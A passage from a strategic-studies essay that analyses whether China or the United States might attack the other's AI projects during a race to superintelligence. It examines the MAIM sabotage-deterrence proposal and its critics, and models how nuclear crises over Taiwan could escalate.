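The pattern fits the model, though four cases cannot prove a rule. The two countries that were attacked had no nuclear weapons, and even a few Chinese weapons made an attack on China much riskier. The 1964 case also shows that American leaders could accept a rival's new weapon if they didn't think it would be decisive. But a rival's nuclear weapons do not guarantee restraint. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

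Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. Analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) say both sides have attacked data centres in the region, including one that handled payments to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Guards reportedly threatened to attack the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

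These attacks show that data centres are easy to find and hard to protect from missiles. They are poor evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI, because the war had already begun and the data centres served other purposes. The Iranian attacks also hit American companies' buildings in countries without nuclear weapons, which is much less dangerous than bombing data centres in Virginia.

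### China behind and considering an attack

If the United States were about to reach superintelligence, China might have the strongest motive to attack, because its leaders could fear losing both their deterrent and their government. They might hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, though Katzke and Futerman note that its nuclear build-up has raised doubts about the promise. A conventional attack would not break the promise, and China's leaders might prefer it because it seemed less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

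China would still have trouble destroying enough American computing power. With seven times China's computing power, the United States would have to lose about 86 per cent of its own before the two were level. China could concentrate its attack on the leading laboratory's computers, but the United States could move the project to another company's data centres. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that the United States and China have most of their data centres on their own territory, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. If China used long-range missiles with conventional warheads, American commanders might not know until the missiles landed that they were not nuclear.

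China could attack the chip factories in Taiwan instead, but this would do little to stop a rapid intelligence explosion. If American computing power was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, like worldwide chip sales, and all new supplies stopped, the United States would have about a fifth less computing power after three months than it would otherwise have had. By the square-root rule used earlier for research labour, this would slow research by only about a tenth. The loss would matter far more if superintelligence were still several years away.

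Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. China might decide to fight partly because it expected to be weaker later, even if it did not aim to attack American AI. This seems more plausible than a surprise strike on data centres in Texas, since China already claims Taiwan and has prepared for a war there.

Chinese leaders may never reach the point of attacking. Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence. The researchers also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. Delaney describes Chinese scepticism about large language models, and officials who share it would see even less reason to attack. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds quickly, but China would probably still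 try theft or covert sabotage before bombing.

### The United States behind after a Chinese surprise

Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS is the best-known discussion of an American attack to stop Chinese AI. In the summary, Stokes proposes rehearsing the decision and warns that the race could make military conflict more likely, but he does not list bombing among his recommendations there.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages from the report saying that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leading state's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A laggard state could also destroy data centres with conventional weapons. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes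 militaires*, quotes him as calling such strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He discusses strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before it is finished. He wants Washington to study the option, but this is not a recommendation to attack.

A 2026 headline on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, said that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. The article acknowledges that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argues that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. It also quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future.

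According to 观察者网, Stokes said at an event that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This is sensible advice even for someone who opposes an attack. A president who waited until an emergency to ask what counts as good evidence would get a rushed answer, and an honest study might show that the evidence would never be good enough. But Beijing would also learn from a public study that its data centres are possible targets, which would give it a reason to spread them out or hide them.

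An American attack would need to destroy less than a Chinese one. If a better method had given China 1.4 times America's effective computing power, as in the earlier example, destroying about 29 per cent of Chinese computing power would bring the two countries level. Finding the right 29 per cent would be harder. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reports that a Chinese initiative plans more than 300 new data centres for commercial and defence use. An attack on them could cut off hospitals and banks without stopping the AGI project.

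Bombing also wouldn't destroy the method, and the United States could gain far more by copying it. Stokes favours preparing to do so, although he admits that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to collect technological secrets. Because the United States has most of the world's AI chips, it would have a good chance of catching up. If it expected to be as strong later as it was now (p₁ = p₂ = 0.6), a war with losses of 0.2 would be worth 0.4 and peace up to 0.46, so it should hold back even when the losses from war are that low.

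An attack would be more tempting if American leaders thought China's lead would become permanent before they could copy anything. But they would have to be right about the lead, the targets and China's reaction, even though the AI itself had surprised them. A government would have less reason to trust its own intelligence in this case than in the other two.

### A leader attacking to keep its monopoly

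The leading state might also attack to stop its rival from catching up. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres while the United States is ahead. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is more likely in this situation than when a state is trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. Clark concludes that a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes the technology is immensely powerful.

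The leader has less to fear from waiting than its rival does, because it would lose its monopoly but still have superintelligence. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.9 now and would fall to 0.5 once its rival caught up, when it could expect to keep half of what was in dispute. Peace is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the leader attacks only if its losses from fighting would be below 0.35. In the earlier example, China attacked if its losses would be below 0.5. The RAND finding is therefore plausible only if an attack by the leader would bring it considerably smaller losses, or be more likely to work, than an attack by its rival.

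A state with superintelligence might disable its rival's data centres through cyberattacks that killed nobody, and it might think its defences could limit retaliation. If the United States were the leader, it would also have fewer chips to destroy than China would in the same position. Such confidence would be dangerous, because the leader could not test its plan against the real target and its rival would still have nuclear weapons. American leaders have also dealt with the loss of a nuclear monopoly. They decided against a preventive war on the Soviet Union and later lived with a Soviet arsenal as large as their own.

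The leader would probably be most tempted to attack when its lead was moderate. With a small lead, an attack would bring too much harm on the leader itself, and with an overwhelming one, it might get what it wanted through threats. A leader would suffer much less from attacking a rival without nuclear weapons, so late starters other than China or the United States might be in more danger of attack.

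If China had a monopoly on superintelligence, it would have more reason to worry about losing it than the United States would in the same position, because the United States has enough chips to overtake China within months. To prevent that, China would have to destroy most of a computing base about seven times the size of its own, on the territory of a nuclear power. If the United States had the monopoly, it could do more damage to a Chinese project trying to catch up, but it would have less need to attack.

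## Whether threats of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance

A state that fears its rival's superintelligence might be able to stop the rival from building it just by threatening to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this idea. The theory is called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, each great power expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance, so none of them starts one.

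### The proposal

Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence. If it keeps control of the AI, China will be at the mercy of the United States, and if it loses control, the AI itself may threaten China. Either way, China has a reason to disable the project, and the United States would have the same reason if China were ahead.

Delaney separates two claims that Hendrycks and his co-authors made about this situation. The first is that MAIM is already the default, because great powers have the motive and the means to disrupt each other's AI projects. The second is that governments should try to preserve it. Someone could accept the first claim and still think the policy was a mistake, for instance because it might lead to nuclear war.

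The threatened sabotage forms an escalation ladder:

1. spying on the rival's project
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres
4. physical attacks on data centres or their power supply
5. wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis writes that such an escalation ladder gives the other side chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough. Delaney's list goes further, to assassinating leading researchers, launching small nuclear strikes, and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the United States to create an electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics across the country.

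To keep the arrangement stable, states would tell each other what would provoke sabotage, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as a bid for dominance. Delaney writes that this means an American who favoured MAIM would not want the country's laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. If China could no longer see into them or hack them, it might turn to missiles.

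MAIM needs four conditions to work:

1. Each state can see what its rival's AI project is doing.
2. They have agreed, or at least understand, what would provoke sabotage.
3. Sabotage works.
4. The victim's retaliation stays limited.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that mutual threats of sabotage could be the default, but only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and is sufficiently able to sabotage it. A large lead makes these conditions harder to meet, because the leading state gets better at both spying and defending itself while its rival falls behind in both.

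### Seeing the project

A state that counts its rival's chips can still miss an advance in algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Its developers credited better algorithms. Arnold also imagines the opposite mistake, in which Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, assumes China is racing to superintelligence, and sabotages the project.

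Arnold thinks China can currently spy on American AI development more easily than the United States can spy on China's. Security at American laboratories is lax, and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but they have close ties to a government that watches its citizens. MAIM would therefore deter an American bid for dominance better than a Chinese one. If China were far ahead, the United States might not know whom to threaten until very late.

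Spying on a project also makes it possible to steal from it. A defender of MAIM, commenting on an essay by its critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, counts the theft of model weights as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the leading state and its rival. But if the leader catches spies copying its model, it will shut them out, and the rival will also lose its ability to monitor the project.

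Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI's Abecassis finds this circular. China can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat. To avoid this problem, China would have to threaten something else, such as American assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would be blackmail on a scale that Abecassis calls unprecedented.

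*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but blames the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. The danger would indeed exist without MAIM, but that doesn't answer the objection, because deterrence works only if the leader expects its rival to notice a bid for dominance.

### Where the line would be

Hendrycks's preferred trigger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement. He expects a recursion to last months, long enough for a rival to detect and disrupt it.

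Deterrence is difficult because laboratories approach full automation in small steps. Suppose AI does 50 per cent of a company's research in January and 5 percentage points more each month. If the automated part takes almost no time, research is ten times as fast as it was before automation by September, when people still do 10 per cent of the work, and 20 times as fast in October. When full automation comes in November, the company has done 30 months of research at the old pace in the previous two months. Yet no single monthly change looked like a reason for war. Strategists call this *salami slicing*, and MIRI's analysis treats it as one of MAIM's main weaknesses.

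Abecassis adds that companies can get closer to automated research without aiming for it, since any model that is better at programming will probably also be better at developing AI. Developers can't reliably predict the abilities of their next model, and they often improve a model considerably after its initial training. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from outside the companies.

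A state threatening sabotage would also have to act quickly. If Beijing needs three months to get a reliable report on an American laboratory, one month to decide and another to prepare an attack, it can act five months after AI begins recursively improving itself. That would be four months early enough if the process takes nine months to produce superintelligence, but a month too late if it takes four. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most projections for this process range from months to years, while Abecassis notes that others find days or weeks plausible.

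Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND made the best-known criticism of the uncertain threshold within days of the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how such a balance might lead to an attack. The leading state thinks its rival is about to sabotage it, so it attacks the rival's cyber forces first, and the rival, expecting this, tries to act even earlier.

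Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft but is still more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. As a last resort, a small early attack can show the other side that it has gone too far.

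This is a good answer to the claim that vague threats never work. It is less convincing for AI research, because both governments would recognise a blackout or an aircraft in the wrong airspace, but not a modest improvement in an AI research assistant. It also does not resolve the RAND objection. Ambiguity may make the leader more careful, but the trailing state still has to decide when to attack, and it has no clear signal either.

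Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power, which outsiders can observe. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines once inspections exist. Agreeing to such limits is politically difficult when one state is already far ahead. With about seven times China's computing power, the United States would give up much more than China under a common limit, and would do so in response to a Chinese threat.

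### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that an attacker could be confident of success, because the victim can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it across many sites or put it underground. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

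Covert sabotage also has limits. Developers track a model's performance throughout training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier saved version. MIRI's analysis also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of a laboratory's chips, research would slow by only about 6 per cent, according to the square-root rule.

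Abecassis has watched players sabotage each other's AI projects in two series of tabletop exercises, one based on *AI 2027*. Progress usually continued, but more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt it, though he admits the sample is small.

Slowing the leader might be enough if the two states were nearly level, but a large lead makes this much harder. Suppose the United States does research at ten times the old pace and China at the old pace. To keep the gap from growing, China would have to shut down American research 90 per cent of the time. If China had also automated its research but had fewer chips, and so worked at 5.3 times the old pace, the figure would still be 47 per cent.

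Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 provide some evidence. According to Georgia Tech, no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three sites went offline, which disrupted banking and payments. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon found structural damage, failed power supplies and water damage from firefighting, but was making progress on repairs within days.

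The threat also seems to have failed as a deterrent. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans but did not succeed. A few drones are weak evidence of what China or the United States could do with hundreds of missiles, but they suggest that one round of strikes would cause only a limited delay.

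Attacking the electricity grid might achieve even less. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American authorities could cut the power to a dangerous AI, found that backup generators and other on-site power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI development is vulnerable now, even if it could be better protected later. The largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a great power could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that the leading state would rather spend on research. Delaney adds that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse could set American AI back by years, and that a few explosions might be enough.

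These points are persuasive for an AI project in 2026 but less so for a state that has pulled far ahead, because its AI could find and repair the weaknesses that saboteurs rely on. A chip blockade works too slowly to stop a rapid intelligence explosion. The nuclear pulse would probably work, but a government that used it would start the nuclear war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

### How much a failed bid would cost

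Even the threat of effective sabotage might not deter a state from seeking dominance. Rehman and his colleagues observed that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going.

Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 10 to the leading state, giving up is worth 0, and a sabotaged bid is worth −1 because of damage and wasted effort. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 in 11, so sabotage would have to work more than about 91 per cent of the time to deter it. If the rival also threatened wider punishment that lowered the value of a sabotaged bid to −20, sabotage would have to work only a little more than a third of the time.

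A state can deter a rival by *denial*, which makes an action unlikely to succeed, or by *punishment*, which makes the rival worse off for having tried. MIRI's Abecassis notes that strategists usually consider denial more stable. Because sabotage probably can't guarantee that an AI project will fail, he expects MAIM to shift towards punishment, which is much more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. If states direct their strongest threats at the most dangerous methods, the rival may choose safer ones. It will also have to spend resources on protection, and if it ignores every warning, others will at least know what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state that foresaw all this would still pursue dominance at any cost.

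The point about methods is the strongest, since it gives even an ambitious leading state a reason to keep people involved in AI research. The cost of protection deters a state less if it has far more chips than its rival. Knowing the leading state's intentions helps the trailing state only if it can still respond.

### Keeping retaliation limited

Sabotage might also start the war that both sides want to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer possible domination by an American AI to nuclear war, in which case the United States could ignore their threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility, as Katzke and Futerman did, that China's leaders would instead risk nuclear war to preserve their sovereignty.

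The leading state could exploit this uncertainty by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney called such a threat "effective hardening" and thought it plausible, though destabilising. If the rival believed the threat, it would protect the project as effectively as concrete fortifications would.

The United States has made no such promise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of an AI deterrence strategy a significant gap and recommends a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement. It mentions sanctions and diplomatic consequences among the responses to stolen model weights or damaged infrastructure. Such mild penalties would help keep a crisis small but would hardly deter a state that feared for its survival.

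The victim would find restraint harder if the data centre also served banks and hospitals, because it might see an attack on one AI project as an attack on its whole society. It also wouldn't always know who attacked it, and might retaliate against the wrong state. That risk remains even if, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur because the damage deters anyway. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't compete by building its own.

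A large lead would probably make the mildest forms of sabotage ineffective first. The leader's AI can repair software much faster than builders can strengthen a data centre, so cyberattacks may stop working while missiles would still work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. China would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing the United States.

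Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, so a government that retaliated against sabotage would have public support. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as officials grasp the stakes, as it did on mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became accepted. That may well happen, but in a 2027 scenario it would have to happen within months.

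### Where the comparison with nuclear deterrence breaks

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after a rival uses its weapons, while MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before the rival has the weapon. Mazarr argues that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. MAIM requires each side to be able and ready to carry out a successful first strike.

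A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference. In a nuclear standoff, a state should strike first only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the up-front cost. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the chance of success is 90 per cent, the prize has to be worth about 12. If the rival has a secure second strike and the chance is only 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth 910, so both sides prefer to wait. Waiting is safe because the ability to retaliate will still be there tomorrow.

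In the model's AI race, the trailing state cannot safely wait. Once the leader has an AI that it controls, its rival can no longer retaliate, and if the leader loses control, the rival suffers too. The trailing state's threat therefore works only for a limited time. Rehman and his colleagues made the same point about MAIM, arguing that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival sabotages it can block the attempt. A leader that expects to do so has a reason to hurry, so the threat could speed up the race it is meant to stop.

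The model assumes that superintelligence brings complete domination. But a rival whose nuclear forces would survive has less reason to risk a war over the leader's AI, so the threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is least credible where nuclear deterrence still works.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics take the nuclear analogy too seriously. They meant it as a teaching aid, and they compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on a better arrangement that they can verify. This answers the complaint that MAIM lacks the features of nuclear deterrence, such as an unmistakable attack and a reliable counterattack. But the Iranian case is a poor model for a state that has fallen behind. The United States was much stronger than Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and it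 still ended up bombing because the threat alone did not work. If the United States led in AI, China would have to act against a stronger, nuclear-armed country. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney conceded that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make it less stable than nuclear deterrence.

### How likely it is to work

Delaney collected the arguments on both sides and put a probability on each step, taking the United States as the leader.

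| Step | Probability if the earlier steps hold | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | China will watch closely, and a takeoff lasting months gives it time to notice | Superintelligence may not overcome nuclear deterrence |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | No American promise would bind the United States once it was dominant | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying |
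| The United States backs down | 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Delaney warns that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

If the United States were already far ahead, China would be more frightened, but sabotage would be harder and the United States would have less reason to stop so close to its goal. If the three probabilities became 90, 40 and 40 per cent, the total would fall to about 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but the direction seems right. If so, threats of sabotage are most likely to work before anyone has a large lead, though at that stage governments may not yet believe that superintelligence is worth a confrontation. In his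 later essay, Mazarr expects governments to stay calm for longer because he thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He would rely on restraint and resilience instead of threats.

Success would also require the trailing state to stop its own project. If China delayed American research by six months and continued its own, a three-month American lead would become a three-month Chinese lead, and the United States would have a strong reason to sabotage China. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, but the United States would have to believe this while China was attacking American data centres.

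## How a crisis could escalate when one side is ahead

A government that never planned to attack may still strike in a crisis because it thinks its rival is about to. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained this danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other will, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*.

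### How fear lowers the threshold for a strike

Suppose a state loses nothing if there is peace, 100 if it is struck first, and 80 if it strikes first, because some of the rival's weapons survive and hit back. If the state thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival is about to attack, its expected loss from waiting is 70, which is less than 80, so it should wait. It should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. This threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, so if the state would lose only 40 by striking first, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

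| What the state believes | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Strikes if it thinks an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the rival's arsenal would survive a first strike | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Its AI can find most of the rival's weapons | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Its AI can find nearly all of them | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| It can destroy very little of the rival's arsenal | 95 | 100 | 95% |
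| The same, and a surprise attack would also end its independence | 95 | 160 | 59% |

Real leaders would probably want more certainty than this before starting a nuclear war, since they could hope the warning was wrong. But they would still be less patient if they thought striking first had become less damaging to their own side.

AI could lower the threshold for striking first even if it didn't work. Suppose an American president believes AI has cut the expected harm from striking first to 40, but the true figure is still 80 because China has hidden its launchers better than the AI can detect. If the president thinks a Chinese attack is 50 per cent likely, striking seems to reduce the expected harm from 50 to 40 but actually raises it to 80.

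Washington is more likely to strike if it trusts its AI. If Beijing thinks Washington does, it has more reason to expect a strike, even if Beijing itself doubts the AI's abilities.

Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Suppose each government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has already decided to attack. It also thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the other's leaders are nervous enough to strike if they see a 5 per cent risk of being attacked. Those leaders would strike, because the risk they see is already 10 per cent, so the total chance of attack is 25 per cent. That would provoke slightly calmer leaders, who strike at a risk of 20 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side has leaders of this kind, the total reaches 45 per cent. A government with a threshold of 80 per cent would still wait, but one with a threshold of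 40 per cent would attack, even though there was only a 10 per cent chance that the other side had already decided to.

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that leaders would calmly plan a first strike just because their chances had improved. He thinks the greater risk comes from reciprocal fears in an intense crisis or at the start of a war. That seems right, because in peacetime the estimated chance of an attack is close to zero, well below even a 10 per cent threshold for striking first.

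A trailing state usually has little to gain from a nuclear first strike, since it can't destroy enough of the leader's arsenal to protect itself. It gains more by making sure its weapons can survive an attack or leave the ground before one lands.

### What the trailing state might do short of war

The precautions below are roughly in the order a frightened government might take them, although new delivery systems take years to develop, so work on them would have to start well before a crisis.

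| Step | How it protects the weapons | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert: crews stand ready, and bombers and missiles carry their warheads | The state can respond faster | It looks like preparation for an attack, and accidents become more likely |
| Dispersal: launchers leave their bases and submarines go to sea | The attacker has to find many moving targets | The leader may strike before the weapons get away |
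| Launch on warning: missiles take off when sensors show an attack coming | The attacker hits empty silos | A false alarm could start a war |
| Delegated launch authority: commanders may fire without a new order | Killing the leadership does not prevent retaliation | One commander's mistake could start a war |
| New delivery systems: orbital weapons, nuclear underwater drones, bombs hidden abroad | They avoid the leader's missile defences | The leader may have no reliable warning, and may treat their discovery as an attack |

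Dispersing missiles to help them survive an attack can provoke one. Suppose China needs two days to move most of its missile trucks out of their garrisons. American commanders who believe their AI can find the trucks in garrison, but not on the road, would have two days in which a strike might work. They can't tell from satellite pictures whether the trucks are leaving to hide or to fire. A state that sends some launchers out at random every week avoids much of this danger, because a few more trucks on the road in a crisis will look less unusual.

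*Launch on warning* leaves leaders very little time to check whether an alarm is real. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much bigger. Suppose a warning system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of producing a convincing false alarm. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one is about 3 per cent. If leaders would believe one such alarm in three, launch on warning adds about a 1 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war during the crisis.

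Delegation protects against an AI that might cut a government off from its forces, but any commander who loses contact then has to guess why. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was out of touch with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. According to members of the crew, the captain thought war might have begun and considered firing. If 40 commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 4 per cent. A cyberattack that the leading state meant only as a demonstration could raise that chance sharply, because many commanders would lose contact at the same time.

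Fearon suggests that states might get past better missile defences by using *fractional orbital bombardment systems*, which put a warhead briefly into orbit so that it can approach from almost any direction. If a state worried that a rival's AI could take control of its missiles in flight, it could programme them on isolated computers and let them fly without further contact. Fearon calls this dangerous, and one obvious reason is that nobody could recall the missiles.

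If the United States were the trailing state, it would depend less on suddenly dispersing its nuclear forces, because several of its missile submarines are always at sea. But it keeps about 400 long-range missiles in fixed silos whose positions China knows. A president who believed that Chinese AI had found the submarines would be under pressure to fire the silo-based missiles on warning of an attack.

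### Why the side with more at stake can resist a stronger one

Fearon's comparison of a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which states bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war, explains how a weaker state can win. A state prefers standing firm to giving way as long as the risk is below

v / (v + C)

where v is the value of winning the dispute and C is the cost of a nuclear war. Suppose Taiwan is worth 100 to China and 30 to the United States, and a nuclear war would cost either of them 1,000.

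| Bidder | Value of winning | Cost of nuclear war | Highest risk it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, over Taiwan | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| China, over Taiwan | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| China, over the survival of its government | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| United States, over Taiwan, trusting its AI to limit the damage | 30 | 200 | 13% |

At first, China is willing to risk more than the United States, no matter how many more warheads the Americans have. Fearon gives the example of Kim Jong Un, who plausibly cares more about staying in power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about removing him.

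A lead in AI helps the United States in this auction only if it reduces the damage that Americans expect from a nuclear war. Better drones or a bigger economy would not change the bids. If American leaders expected only 200 in damage from a nuclear war, they would accept a risk of up to 13 per cent and China would have to back down. If they were wrong about the damage, they would be accepting an expected loss of about 130 for something worth 30.

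The leading state can also push its rival to take greater risks by demanding too much. China might give way over inspections of ships near Taiwan, but it would run far greater risks to save its government. A state with a large lead therefore has a strong reason to keep its demands small, even if it believes it could win a bigger contest.

In a nuclear crisis, each side can press the other to back down by raising the risk of all-out nuclear war, but both sides bear that risk. Neither knows how much risk the other will accept, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much it will accept itself. One side could raise the risk by using a single nuclear weapon, for example against ships at sea, and nothing guarantees that the escalation will stop before all-out war.

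### A Taiwan crisis during a large lead

Taiwan is the most likely setting for such a contest. The island is important for chips, and the United States deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan.

The year 2027 matters for Taiwan independently of AI. In February 2023, CIA director William Burns said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had told the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this didn't mean Xi had decided to do so. In 2026, US intelligence agencies assessed that China's leaders did not plan to invade in 2027. An assessment of present plans can't show what those leaders would do after an unexpected American breakthrough. Still, it gives American officials who see Chinese forces moving in 2027 a reason not to assume that the forces are following an invasion timetable.

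Suppose that in the autumn of 2027 American laboratories have automated their research and are rapidly extending their lead. China starts stopping ships and aircraft that carry chips from Taiwan, and offers to let them through if Washington accepts inspections of its largest AI projects. It is too late for this to slow American research effectively. A full year without new chips would leave American companies with about 40 per cent of the computing power they would otherwise have had and make research a little over a third slower, but a rapid intelligence explosion could be over by then. China might still hope that the threat to the world economy would persuade Washington to negotiate.

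The United States sends warships. To protect them, American forces use their best AI to look for launchers whose missiles could sink the ships. Some of these launchers carry the DF-26, a Chinese missile that can be fitted with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. So the Americans are also looking for part of China's nuclear force, whether or not they mean to. Chinese leaders see a threat to their nuclear deterrent and send more launchers out of their bases. American analysts see the launchers leaving and conclude that China may be about to fire.

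By now each side has taken a step it considers defensive, and each has more reason to expect an attack. The American lead makes the situation worse. Chinese leaders may think their launchers will become easier to find every week, so they feel pressure to act soon. American leaders may think they could destroy the launchers now and limit the damage from any that survive, which makes them more willing to strike.

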